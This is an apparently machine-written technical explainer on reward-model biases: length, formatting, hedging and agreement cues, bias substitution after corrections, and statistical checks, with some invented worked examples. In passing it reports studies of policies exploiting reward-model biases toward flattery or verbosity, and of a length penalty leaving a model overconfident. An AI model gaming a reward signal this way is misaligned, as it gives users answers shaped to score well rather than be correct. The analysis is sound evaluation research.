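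### Why the same prompt has to appear on both sides

RM-Bench blocks the rule by crossing style with correctness on every prompt, so the right answer is the longer one in one comparison and the shorter one in the other. A rule that uses only the prompt and the length has to favour the same length in both comparisons. It therefore gets one comparison right and the other wrong, and averages 50% however well it recognises the type of prompt.

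Collecting subsets from different sources doesn't have this effect. Each type of prompt comes mostly with one direction of the cue, so the prompt carries information about the label. In the example, this information adds 24 points. Adding more subsets with conflicting cues only gives the model more types to learn, and changing their weights in the average doesn't fix the problem.

Balancing the cue within each subset is better. If the longer answer is right in half of the open questions, then a = 0.5 and the formula gives 50% for any t. But a balanced subset can still contain finer types with opposite imbalances, such as requests for definitions, where short answers tend to be right, and requests for advice, where long ones do. Crossing the cue on each prompt, so that the longer answer is right in one version and the shorter in another, rules this out because the type of prompt no longer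 predicts which length is right.

The crossed design blocks only shortcuts based on the prompt and the crossed cue. If the wrong answers share another feature that survives the rewriting, such as phrasing typical of the model that wrote them, a reward model can still use that feature to identify them.

### Do trained reward models do this?

No published experiment appears to show an ordinary reward model favouring long answers to one type of prompt and short answers to another. There is evidence that reward models have the abilities this would require, and some results hint at this behaviour.

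Reward models seem able to recognise the type of prompt. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) froze an existing reward model and added five small scoring units called experts, along with a router that sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. They trained the experts and the router on preference labels alone, using questions from four areas: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. On average, 84.8% of the 50 test examples that the router assigned most strongly to each expert came from a single area. When they used 20 experts on a larger collection, one specialised in competition mathematics and another in requests for help with illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities.

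Since the underlying model was frozen, its activations must already have contained enough information to separate these prompts. But the experts separated cleanly only after Wang, Mu and colleagues added penalties that pushed each prompt towards one expert and made the experts' scores differ. Without the penalties, the router spread its weight almost evenly and the experts behaved much alike. The 84.8% covers only the clearest examples, so it isn't comparable to the 90% in the invented benchmark. The experiment measured where each expert was accurate, which doesn't show whether any favoured longer responses.

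The Skywork-Reward-V2 series may rely on a cue whose effect depends on the prompt. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the series' 1.7-billion-parameter model on style conflicts built from human votes on chat answers. The model agreed with the votes only 22.9% of the time, so it must have responded strongly to something people did not prefer. On grade-school maths, Fein and colleagues found newer models that penalised padded answers, including at least one from the same series. These results could mean that the series rewards elaborate style in chat and punishes length in maths, but the two tests used different models, cues and kinds of pair, so the comparison is only suggestive.

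The Gemma model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained by patterning is a closer case, because both figures come from one model. After retraining, its estimated cue weight was about zero on chat prompts and −0.59 on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. So one model's response to style can differ a lot between types of prompt. But on the harmless prompts, the model may have been responding to refusal wording instead of length.

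A model can learn opposite length preferences only if its training labels favour longer answers on some prompts and shorter answers on others. Human votes mostly seem to differ in how strongly they favour longer answers. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on chatbots that search the web, estimated how much length raises an answer's chance of winning. The coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts and 0.156 on factual lookups, where people still leaned towards longer answers, but less strongly. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on questions about scientific literature, found 0.141, compared with 0.25 on the general platform Chatbot Arena. Sources also differ on cues other than length. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), votes from general chat platforms don't seem to favour more polite or less harmful answers, while the other preference datasets it examined do.

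Developers also train on constructed pairs, which can contain real reversals. For example, a model trained on maths pairs from a source like PRM Math's could learn that terse solutions win on maths problems and do well on that subset without checking a calculation. None of the experiments above tested this by varying how closely the training data resembled a benchmark's subsets.

A toy experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows how a rule tied to one source can fail elsewhere. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of them from the same category. A reward model trained only on sets with four fruits could succeed by picking whatever wasn't a fruit. On other categories, such models often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, probably because they had learned this kind of rule.

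### When people want longer answers

A length preference that changes with the prompt isn't necessarily a fault. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that people want detail for some questions and a direct answer for others, so suppressing length everywhere removes part of what people want. They trained reward models on WebGPT and compared ordinary training with three remedies. One balances the data by length, as Singhal and colleagues did. Another, ODIN, trains separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score. Their own, ALBM, keeps the length score but multiplies it by a weight that depends on the prompt.

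The table gives accuracy in percent, converted from their failure rates, with estimates of q and b from the earlier formulas.

| Method | Overall | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen | q | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 0.25 | +0.61 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 0.30 | +0.21 |

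Balancing and ODIN both lowered overall accuracy, and the loss came entirely from pairs in which the longer answer was chosen. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and describe them as questions where people want longer answers. But they sorted the pairs by which answer was chosen, without looking at the question, so the two groups are aligned and opposed pairs. Any method that weakens a preference for length will tend to lose accuracy on the aligned pairs, so the loss doesn't show that people wanted longer answers to those questions.

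The drop in overall accuracy is also weak evidence that length mattered to quality. The figures for ordinary training imply that the longer answer won about 59% of the pairs. With that share and q = 0.25, removing the length preference completely would lower accuracy from 62.2% to 59.9% even if the model judged content as well as before. This 2.3-point drop accounts for most of the loss in accuracy with balanced data and about half of it with ODIN.

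ALBM did better on WebGPT, and its estimated q is the highest in the table. It may judge content better, but a length weight that varies usefully with the prompt can look like content sensitivity, as the invented benchmark shows. The correlation between ALBM's scores and length was only −0.02, yet it was 16 points more accurate when the longer answer was chosen. A correlation near zero over all prompts therefore doesn't mean that length no longer affects the scores. The accuracy gain also didn't extend to Stack, or to two other base models on WebGPT, where ALBM scored below ordinary training.

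Bu and colleagues also ran a test that sorted questions by subject, using four online forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed. ALBM's sensitivity to length followed the differences in human ratings between forums more closely than the other models' did. This is better evidence for a prompt-dependent preference, but the measure ignores whether accuracy rose or fell, so it couldn't show whether a model switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones.

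### Length as a sign of quality

People may reward longer answers because they often contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) split an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy. It usually grows with length.

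They tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 writing the answers and also judging them against its own standard answers:

- **Changing desirability:** Answers that were biased, illogical or toxic lost most comparisons even when they had about as much information as the standard ones. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and it also won less than half the time.
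- **Changing information:** Detailed answers beat the standard ones, and concise answers lost to them.

The repeated answers are the most useful result here because they show that the judge didn't prefer answers just for being longer. But repetition is an obvious flaw, so the test is weaker evidence of how the judge treats padding that reads well.

Human raters had similar preferences, choosing the concise answers over the standard ones 10.8% of the time and the detailed answers 61.6% of the time. When Hu and colleagues replaced the standard answers with ones in the same 200-word range as the answer being tested, the figures were 29.6% and 56.0%. Matching the lengths roughly halved both distances from 50%, so a large part of the preference, but not all of it, was related to length.

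All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested also scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. The researchers call this length bias, but human raters ranked the answers in the same order, and the researchers themselves say the detailed answers contained more information. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether the reward models responded to the information or to the length. Huang and colleagues defend the longer chosen answers in Long-form RewardBench on similar grounds.

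Shortening an answer can remove something important. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested language models with a stored note that the user likes short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. Optional items fell further, from 45% to 23%, so the model did prioritize the critical items. Across the models tested, most of the loss came from the shorter length itself.

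In medicine, however, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that people chose longer answers even when extra length wasn't associated with better safety. Length is therefore an unreliable sign of quality even when the stakes are high. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but acknowledges that the right correlation between length and human preference may not be zero.

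The best length also depends on the person. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% asked for a shorter one. People who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A reward model that is given only the current prompt can't account for these differences, so even a well-chosen length preference for each type of prompt will be wrong for some users.

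### Telling a shortcut from a good rule

Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is also a rule that depends on the prompt, but it is correct because recognising the type of request is part of the task. So a rule isn't a shortcut just because it depends on the prompt.

A better test is to keep the cue fixed and worsen the content of the favoured answer until the other answer is clearly better. If the rule still favours the worsened answer, it is a shortcut.

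To test for a length shortcut, we can take a long answer to the job interview question that deserves to win and replace its advice with equally long bad advice, such as arriving an hour late and insulting the interviewer. A model following the rule "favour the longer answer to open questions" would still choose it, so the rule is a shortcut, even though it is right 80% of the time in the example. A model that favoured the long answer for its useful detail would change its choice. When a user asks for 500 words, length deserves some weight because it is part of the request, but 500 words of nonsense still shouldn't beat 450 words of good advice.

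For refusals, suppose a prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's house. An answer that apologises and declines is better than one that gives a vague hint. But if the first answer apologises and then gives full instructions, the vague hint is better because it does less harm. A rule that favours refusal wording on harmful prompts is a shortcut, since it still picks the answer with the apology. The rule "don't help with the burglary" picks the vague hint. Ordinary refusal pairs can't separate these two rules, because the answer that apologises usually gives no help.

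Totals over all prompts can hide opposite preferences about refusals. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusals barely distinguish chosen from rejected answers in human preference data, and concluded that refusal alone doesn't introduce a strong bias. But the same result would appear if people favoured refusals of harmful requests and disliked refusals of harmless ones, since the two preferences would cancel.

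The criterion is harder to apply to a trained model than to a written rule, since a model may keep its choice because it failed to detect that the content got worse. Huang and colleagues inserted false or harmful statements into long answers, and put similar but true or harmless statements in the same places in a second copy, so the two copies were close in length and differed mainly in content. A Skywork reward model detected the errors more often when they came near the end of an answer. Missing an early error would be a failure to judge content, but a length preference wouldn't be needed to explain it.

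Keeping the cue fixed is also difficult, because length and content usually change together. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) therefore write two sets of answer pairs, one with the same meaning at different lengths and one with different content at similar lengths. They assume that any preference between answers of similar length reflects content. This assumption is too strong, because the answers may still differ in formatting or tone, which would also have to stay fixed.

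The criterion works best when the damage to the content is obvious. If a long answer has one small error and twice as much useful advice as the short one, people may reasonably disagree about which is better, so a model that favours the long answer hasn't necessarily used a shortcut.

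## Does removing one bias strengthen another?

Removing one bias can strengthen another when the two cues are correlated. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The corrections described so far changed how strongly a reward model favours length or elaborate style, and most of the tests measured only the cue being corrected. A test that splits pairs by length alone can miss a growing preference for formatting or confident wording.

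### An example with two cues

Suppose a reward model responds to both length and formatting, so that

gap = q + b_L × s_L + b_F × s_F + noise

Here s_L is +1 if the chosen answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter, and s_F is +1 if the chosen answer is more formatted and −1 if it is less formatted. Let q = 1, b_L = 0.8 and b_F = 0.4. In 75% of the training pairs the longer answer is also the more formatted one, so the correlation between the two cues is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

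A developer now retrains the model in a way that stops it from using length. Formatting still predicts length, so it can partly take over. When the chosen answer is more formatted, s_L averages +0.5, and the old length effect adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the gap. If content varies independently of both cues, a least-squares fit credits that 0.4 to formatting:

new b_F = b_F + correlation × b_L = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

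The length weight is zero, but the formatting weight has doubled. The table shows accuracy in percent on a benchmark where all four combinations of the cues are equally common.

| Chosen answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, more formatted | 98.6 | 96.4 |
| Longer, less formatted | 91.9 | 57.9 |
| Shorter, more formatted | 72.6 | 96.4 |
| Shorter, less formatted | 42.1 | 57.9 |
| All longer | 95.3 | 77.2 |
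| All shorter | 57.3 | 77.2 |
| All more formatted | 85.6 | 96.4 |
| All less formatted | 67.0 | 57.9 |
| All pairs | 76.3 | 77.2 |

The 38-point gap between the subsets split by length has disappeared and the average has risen slightly, but the gap between the subsets split by formatting has grown from 19 points to 39. The result looks like a complete success only when the benchmark is split by length alone.

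On a benchmark with the same correlation as the training data, the model would still score 86.8% when the chosen answer is longer and 67.5% when it is shorter. The developer might then blame length and correct for it again, although the model no longer uses it.

### When the reward model's other weights stay the same

A correction that subtracts a length term from finished scores doesn't retrain anything, so the weight on formatting stays where it was. A language model trained on the corrected scores can still change in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues analyse a simple case in which features of the answers follow a normal distribution and training penalises the model, with strength β, for drifting from its starting point. The average of each feature then shifts by

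(sum over all rewarded features of weight × covariance with this feature) / β

Suppose the reward gives a weight of 1 to length and 1 to confident wording, both features have variance 1, and β = 1.

| Correlation in the starting model's answers | Reward for length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Kept | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | Removed | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | Kept | +1.5 | +1.5 |
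| +0.5 | Removed | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence if the starting model's longer answers are less confident, perhaps because hedging takes words, but reduces the rise if they are more confident. This is the opposite of the retraining example, where a positive correlation strengthened the second cue.

Lamparth and colleagues use this dependence on the starting model in a proof. They hold the reward model, the correction and the benchmark fixed and vary only the starting model. The benchmark results stay the same, but the trained model's answers improve in some cases and worsen in others, with or without a change in the second cue. The proof relies on benchmark answers that differ from those the starting model writes, so a developer who tests on the starting model's own answers can in principle estimate the shifts.

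### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested substitution in practice by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, using scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each answer's score for every 100 tokens it contained, and ran each setting four times.

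They then tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and asked it how likely its answer was to be right. All figures except length are percentages.

| | Untrained | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Accuracy, TriviaQA | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
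| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| Right answers abandoned after the user objected | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate on factual questions and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty had neither effect. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same, so the model probably hadn't suffered a general loss of knowledge.

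Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty, so "overconfident" is a fair description. The gap grew mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by 4. The accuracy estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which the reward model already scored lower. Fein and colleagues had found this bias in the same reward model, whose accuracy fell by 27 points on average when a correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. But the training experiment didn't test whether the reward for confident wording caused the change, and a bias against hedging doesn't by itself explain a 15-point loss of factual accuracy.

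The strongest penalty also did more than cancel a preference for length. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, though a 256-token limit during training may have limited the increase. The weaker penalty already made answers slightly shorter than the untrained model's, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to establish with four runs. The clear damage appeared under the strongest penalty, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than the untrained model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about shortening answers sharply than about removing a length bias exactly.

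### Removing a direction from the model's activations

Fein and colleagues correct reward models by null-space projection, which removes one direction from the internal activations:

1. Collect answers that differ in the cue. For length, these are concise and padded versions of correct solutions to maths questions.
2. Record the reward model's last activations before the score, written as a list of numbers h.
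3. Subtract the average h of the concise answers from that of the padded ones. Scale the difference to length 1 and call it p.
4. For every new answer, replace h with h − (p · h) × p and compute the score from the result.

The term p · h measures how far the activations point along p. Step 4 sets this component to zero and leaves everything at right angles to p unchanged. It also removes information about content that lies along p.

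The method worked well against length bias in several models. Before projection, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI ranked the right answer higher 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% when it was padded. After projection, it did so 82% of the time for concise answers and 76% for padded ones. Projection also removed a strong preference for padding in the older DeBERTa model, but its accuracy was then about 46% whether the right answer was concise or padded, no better than guessing.

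The uncertainty cue was an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding it to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models before projection, and by less than 2 points in every model afterwards. Projection had mixed effects on position bias, a preference for options listed early or late. On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while one Skywork model's stayed near 7.6.

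The method failed on agreement with the user. On the BigBench questions, one Skywork model accepted a user's wrong suggestion in 36.5% of cases where it would otherwise have been right. Projection cut this to 16.0%, but it also cut the model's acceptance of helpful suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, the Allen Institute model accepted wrong suggestions more often after projection and right ones less often. Agreement with true and false statements apparently shares much of the same representation, so removing a single direction affects both.

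Removing the length, position, uncertainty and stated confidence directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### When the length bias itself comes back

A correction can also fail to reduce the bias it targets when it is applied to different answers. Projection to remove length bias raised the correlation between the Allen Institute model's scores and answer length on RewardBench 2 from 0.369 to 0.441. The projection removed a direction derived from maths solutions, where this model had marked down padding, so long answers then scored relatively higher. Fein and colleagues think the model had overcorrected for length and that the projection eased this. That fits the maths results, but the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, so there is little sign that the change helped there.

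Both correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect which prompts call for long answers. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues show how much this matters for LWR, the correction that subtracts the usual score at each length. They had a small language model write 64 answers to each of 512 held-out AlpacaEval prompts. Averaged over five reward models, LWR reduced the size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The table gives the average correlation within prompts.

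| Reward model | No correction | LWR | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |

After LWR, the within-prompt correlation between score and length was stronger in three of the four newer models, and the scores of all four now favoured shorter answers. On grade-school maths questions, all five models instead favoured longer answers after LWR. Projection, using a direction fitted to long and short answers to the same prompts, brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for every model on AlpacaEval.

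The effect on the selected answers was small. In comparisons that adjust for length, answers chosen with LWR beat those chosen without it between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. Maths accuracy changed by less than a point for four models and fell by 3.6 points for the Allen Institute model. These results show that length bias survived or reversed, but they don't show whether another cue took over, because the experiment didn't measure other cues.

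### More exclamation marks, but also less of everything

Shinoda and colleagues did measure several cues after training. They used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Gemma 2 9B on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. They counted surface features in the trained model's answers to the MT-Bench questions. The table gives averages per answer.

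| Reward model and correction | Length | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,323 | 7.80 | 0.42 | 14.82 |
| GRM, none | 1,538 | 8.62 | 0.50 | 21.22 |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 0.66 | 18.30 |
| GRM, LWR | 1,446 | 8.40 | 0.62 | 19.98 |
| FsfairX, none | 1,612 | 7.85 | 0.24 | 18.64 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,346 | 6.65 | 0.24 | 15.25 |
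| FsfairX, LWR | 1,289 | 6.20 | 0.20 | 14.20 |

With GRM, both length corrections increased the number of exclamation marks, while the other three features fell. The increase was small, at one extra mark in every six to eight answers, and Shinoda and colleagues give no margin of error.

Both corrections weakened the preference for exclamation marks in GRM's labels, but the trained model still used more of them. Among preference pairs whose answers had different numbers of exclamation marks, the preferred answer had more in 67.6% of cases without a correction, 59.0% with the length penalty and 66.3% with LWR. The increase could be due to a correlation between exclamation marks and brevity in the model's own answers, as in the calculation with the starting model, or to chance.

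With FsfairX, answers became shorter and had fewer paragraph breaks and bold markers, and exclamation marks didn't rise. Much of the drop in formatting is because shorter answers have less room for it. There were 11.6 bold markers per 1,000 units of length without a correction, 11.3 with the penalty and 11.0 with LWR. So the corrections didn't shift the bias to formatting, but they also did little to reduce how densely the model formatted its text.

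### How common is bias substitution?

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though two of those results come from the survey's own retests. Twelve reported better results after training or selection but didn't track a full set of other cues. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the effect on answer quality. The survey shows that researchers rarely look for substitution, but it doesn't show that substitution usually happens.

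Their formal definition is also broader than the name suggests. It includes any change in another irrelevant feature, even a decrease, as long as answer quality doesn't improve. In their proof's example, the second cue decreases. So a correction that made answers both shorter and less formatted could count as substitution, even though neither bias had grown.

Lamparth and colleagues report examples of the narrower effect from earlier work on image classification, where suppressing one known shortcut made models rely more on another. In a separate language-model experiment, training with a length penalty still ended in over-cautious refusals, but the researchers didn't compare how often these occurred with and without the penalty.

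Other evidence suggests that some biases rise or fall together. Li and colleagues' training method, DIR, brought planted preferences for bold type and for lists both close to 50%. A study that Lamparth and colleagues cite found that training a model to exploit a reward model's bias toward either flattery or verbosity increased both. Correcting for length might therefore also reduce flattery.

Yet shorter answers can also be the more flattering ones. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could favour such answers, although in their training experiment the model didn't give in to objections significantly more or less often. Whether flattering answers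 are longer or shorter evidently depends on the kind of answer and the kind of agreement, so a correction's side effects are hard to predict from one dataset.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues, whose formula for the weight on a cue appeared earlier, propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that may differ in length, formatting or other cues. With a target of 50% for each answer, the training penalty is

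ln(exp(gap/2) + exp(−gap/2))

The average loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.81 when it is 1 and 1.13 when it is 2. Since the content is equally good, any gap must come from something other than content quality, and training shrinks the weights that produce the gap.

The differences between the tied answers determine which weights shrink. The next table uses the earlier two-cue example, with as many ties added as there are labelled pairs. It relies on the same small-gap approximation as the earlier formula.

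| Ties added | Length weight | Formatting weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Differ only in length | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Differ in length and formatting independently | 0.43 | 0.29 |

When ties differ only in length, the weight on length falls, but formatting takes over part of its effect. Varying length and formatting independently reduces both weights. They need to vary independently because, if the longer answer in every tie were also the more formatted one, a model could give both answers the same score by rewarding formatting and penalising length by the same amount.

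*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) tries to get the same benefit from fewer ties. It estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on irrelevant features and keeps the most useful ones. It also offers a rule that needs less computation, because it only runs the model on the ties and doesn't compute training updates. In experiments with simple statistical models, neural networks and language models, the researchers reversed the misleading correlation and found that the selected ties gave higher accuracy than a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

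These experiments used fully or partly controlled data and already had a pool of ties. To create ties for ordinary preference data, someone would have to rewrite answers to change their length, formatting and tone without changing their quality. If a shortened answer loses a useful detail, labelling the pair a tie teaches the reward model to ignore that detail.

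## How can one tell better judgement from a change of bias?

Better judgement should raise accuracy on both matched and opposed pairs, while a change of bias mainly raises accuracy on either aligned or opposed pairs and lowers it on the other. Anyone with a reward model's scores for each pair can do a basic check of which happened using some counting and a regression, but a stronger check requires edited answers.

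### From pair scores to three accuracies

1. Choose the cues before looking at the results, and measure them in every answer. A short program can count characters, headings, list items, bold passages and refusal phrases.
2. For each cue, subtract the rejected answer's value from the chosen answer's. Treat the pair as matched if the difference is small (for instance, if the lengths are within 10% of each other), and otherwise as aligned or opposed.
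3. Count the three kinds of pair in each subset.
4. Work out what rules such as "prefer the longer answer" would score, giving half a point for each matched pair.
5. Calculate the reward model's accuracy on each kind of pair, before and after the change.

Here are the counts for an invented benchmark with two subsets:

| Subset | Longer answer chosen | Similar length | Shorter answer chosen | "Prefer longer" scores | "Prefer shorter" scores |
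|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 130 | 30 | 40 | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Trick questions | 30 | 40 | 130 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| All | 160 | 70 | 170 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

In the bottom row, neither rule beats guessing by much, but a rule that prefers longer answers to everyday requests and shorter answers to trick questions scores 73.8%. Readers need the counts for each subset to notice this.

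Suppose a developer retrains a reward model and its score on this benchmark rises from 65% to 72%. The last two columns count the pairs on which the two versions disagree.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Old version right | New version right | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 160 | 144 (90%) | 120 (75%) | 7 | 31 |
| Matched | 70 | 49 (70%) | 50 (71%) | 8 | 7 |
| Opposed | 170 | 68 (40%) | 119 (70%) | 60 | 9 |
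| All | 400 | 261 (65%) | 289 (72%) | 75 | 47 |

The whole gain comes from opposed pairs, and the model gets 24 fewer aligned pairs right than before. Accuracy on matched pairs barely changed, so most of the improvement comes from a weaker preference for length. Both versions also score below the rule that uses only length and the type of request, so neither total is evidence that the model judges content.

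Evaluators should also calculate the aligned and opposed accuracies within each subset. The two accuracies can be equal overall even when a model follows opposite rules in different subsets, as in the earlier example of a prompt-dependent length rule.

### Regressing the score gap on the cue

Unlike accuracy, a regression uses the size of the score gap. For each subset, fit

score gap = intercept + slope × cue difference + error

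where both differences are the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's. The intercept is the expected gap when the cue is equal, and the slope is the change in the gap for each extra unit of the cue. Dividing both by the standard deviation of the error gives estimates of content sensitivity q and cue weight b.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the error matters because two reward models may use different scales. Suppose retraining lowers the intercept from 0.8 to 0.4, the slope from 0.5 to 0.1, and the standard deviation of the error from 1.6 to 0.5. The raw intercept halves, but q rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The cue weight falls from 0.31 to 0.20, a much smaller drop than that in the raw slope.

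Fitting one line to the whole benchmark can hide a positive slope in one subset and a negative slope in another. Cues that tend to occur together, such as length and formatting, belong in the same regression, or the slope for one will include part of the other's effect.

A straight line may also be a poor fit for the relationship between length and score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trained a small neural network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Using the logarithm of length, or fitting short and long answers separately, captures this pattern better than a single straight line.

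Like a correlation, the regression can't prove that the model uses the cue, since the longer answers may also be better. The intercept has a similar weakness because it includes every unmeasured property that chosen answers share, such as the phrasing of the model that wrote them.

### Reading the pattern

| Aligned | Matched | Opposed | Most likely explanation | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
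| Up | Up | Up | Better judgement of content | The model may have found another cue that the chosen answers share |
| Steady | Steady | Up | A smaller bias, with aligned accuracy too close to 100% to fall visibly | A gain in judgement may be too small to detect on the matched pairs |
| Down | Steady | Up | A change of bias | The bias may have shrunk or reversed, and the cue may have deserved some weight |
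| Steady | Up | Steady | None of the simple explanations fits | It could be chance, or a second cue that differs within the matched pairs |

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained on curated data fit the first row, and the length correction that reversed FsfairX's bias fits the third.

How to interpret the second row depends on how high aligned accuracy was at the start. With q = 2, reducing b from 1 to 0.5 raises opposed accuracy from 84.1% to 93.3% but lowers aligned accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.4%. Few benchmarks are large enough to detect a loss that small. If aligned accuracy starts well below 100% and holds steady while opposed accuracy rises, the model has probably improved at judging content too. For example, aligned accuracy stays at 90.3% if q rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as b falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Matched accuracy should then rise from 69.1% to 78.8%, which is worth checking.

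When accuracy rises only on the matched pairs, the first thing to check is what they are matched on. Two answers of equal length can differ in formatting, and a model that has started to prefer headings may score higher on those pairs. Better judgement could also produce this pattern if the model's response to length became more erratic at the same time, cancelling the gain on the other two splits.

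### How much of the change could be chance?

If a model gets a share p of n pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For accuracy near 50%, that is about 7 percentage points on a subset of 47 pairs, such as GPTOut in RewardBench, and about 2.3 points on the 456 pairs of Chat Hard.

Tülu-2-DPO-7B scored 40.4% on GPTOut, which is 19 right answers out of 47. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 28% to 55%, so the score is compatible with guessing (50%), unlike the same model's 23 out of 92 on GPTInst. Across all 23 subsets of RewardBench, we should expect about one to change by more than two standard errors through luck alone.

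Two versions of a model should be compared pair by pair, because they tend to get the same pairs right and the same pairs wrong. Treating their scores as two separate samples counts that shared difficulty as noise. Only the pairs that one version gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is better, and the standard error of the net change in correct answers is roughly the square root of the number of such pairs.

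In the invented benchmark, the new version fixes 75 errors and makes 47 new ones, so the two versions disagree on 122 pairs. The standard error of the gain is about the square root of 122, which is 11 pairs, or 2.8 points. The gain of 7 points is therefore two and a half standard errors. Treating the scores as separate samples would give a larger standard error of 3.3 points. Comparing the versions on the same pairs reduces the standard error more when they agree more often. If the new version had fixed 37 errors and made 9 new ones, the gain would still be 28 pairs, but the standard error would be only 1.7 points. McNemar's test uses the same two counts to calculate a p-value.

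In this example, the versions disagree on 15 of the 70 matched pairs, so the gain of 1.4 points has a standard error of 5.5 points. The true change could be anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 12. The benchmark gives strong evidence that the bias changed, but almost none about whether judgement improved. A developer would need several hundred matched pairs to tell.

These calculations assume that pairs are independent, but they often aren't. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from each original pair, and a model that misses the error in the wrong answer may fail several of them together. The usual remedy is to resample prompts, keeping each prompt's nine comparisons together, and see how much the result varies. If the two versions come from separate training runs, the developer should also repeat the training, because even a precise comparison of two models can't show whether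 the training method or the random seed made the difference.

### Editing the cue while keeping the content

Editing only the cue is a stronger test than sorting existing pairs, but a language model asked to change one property usually changes others too.

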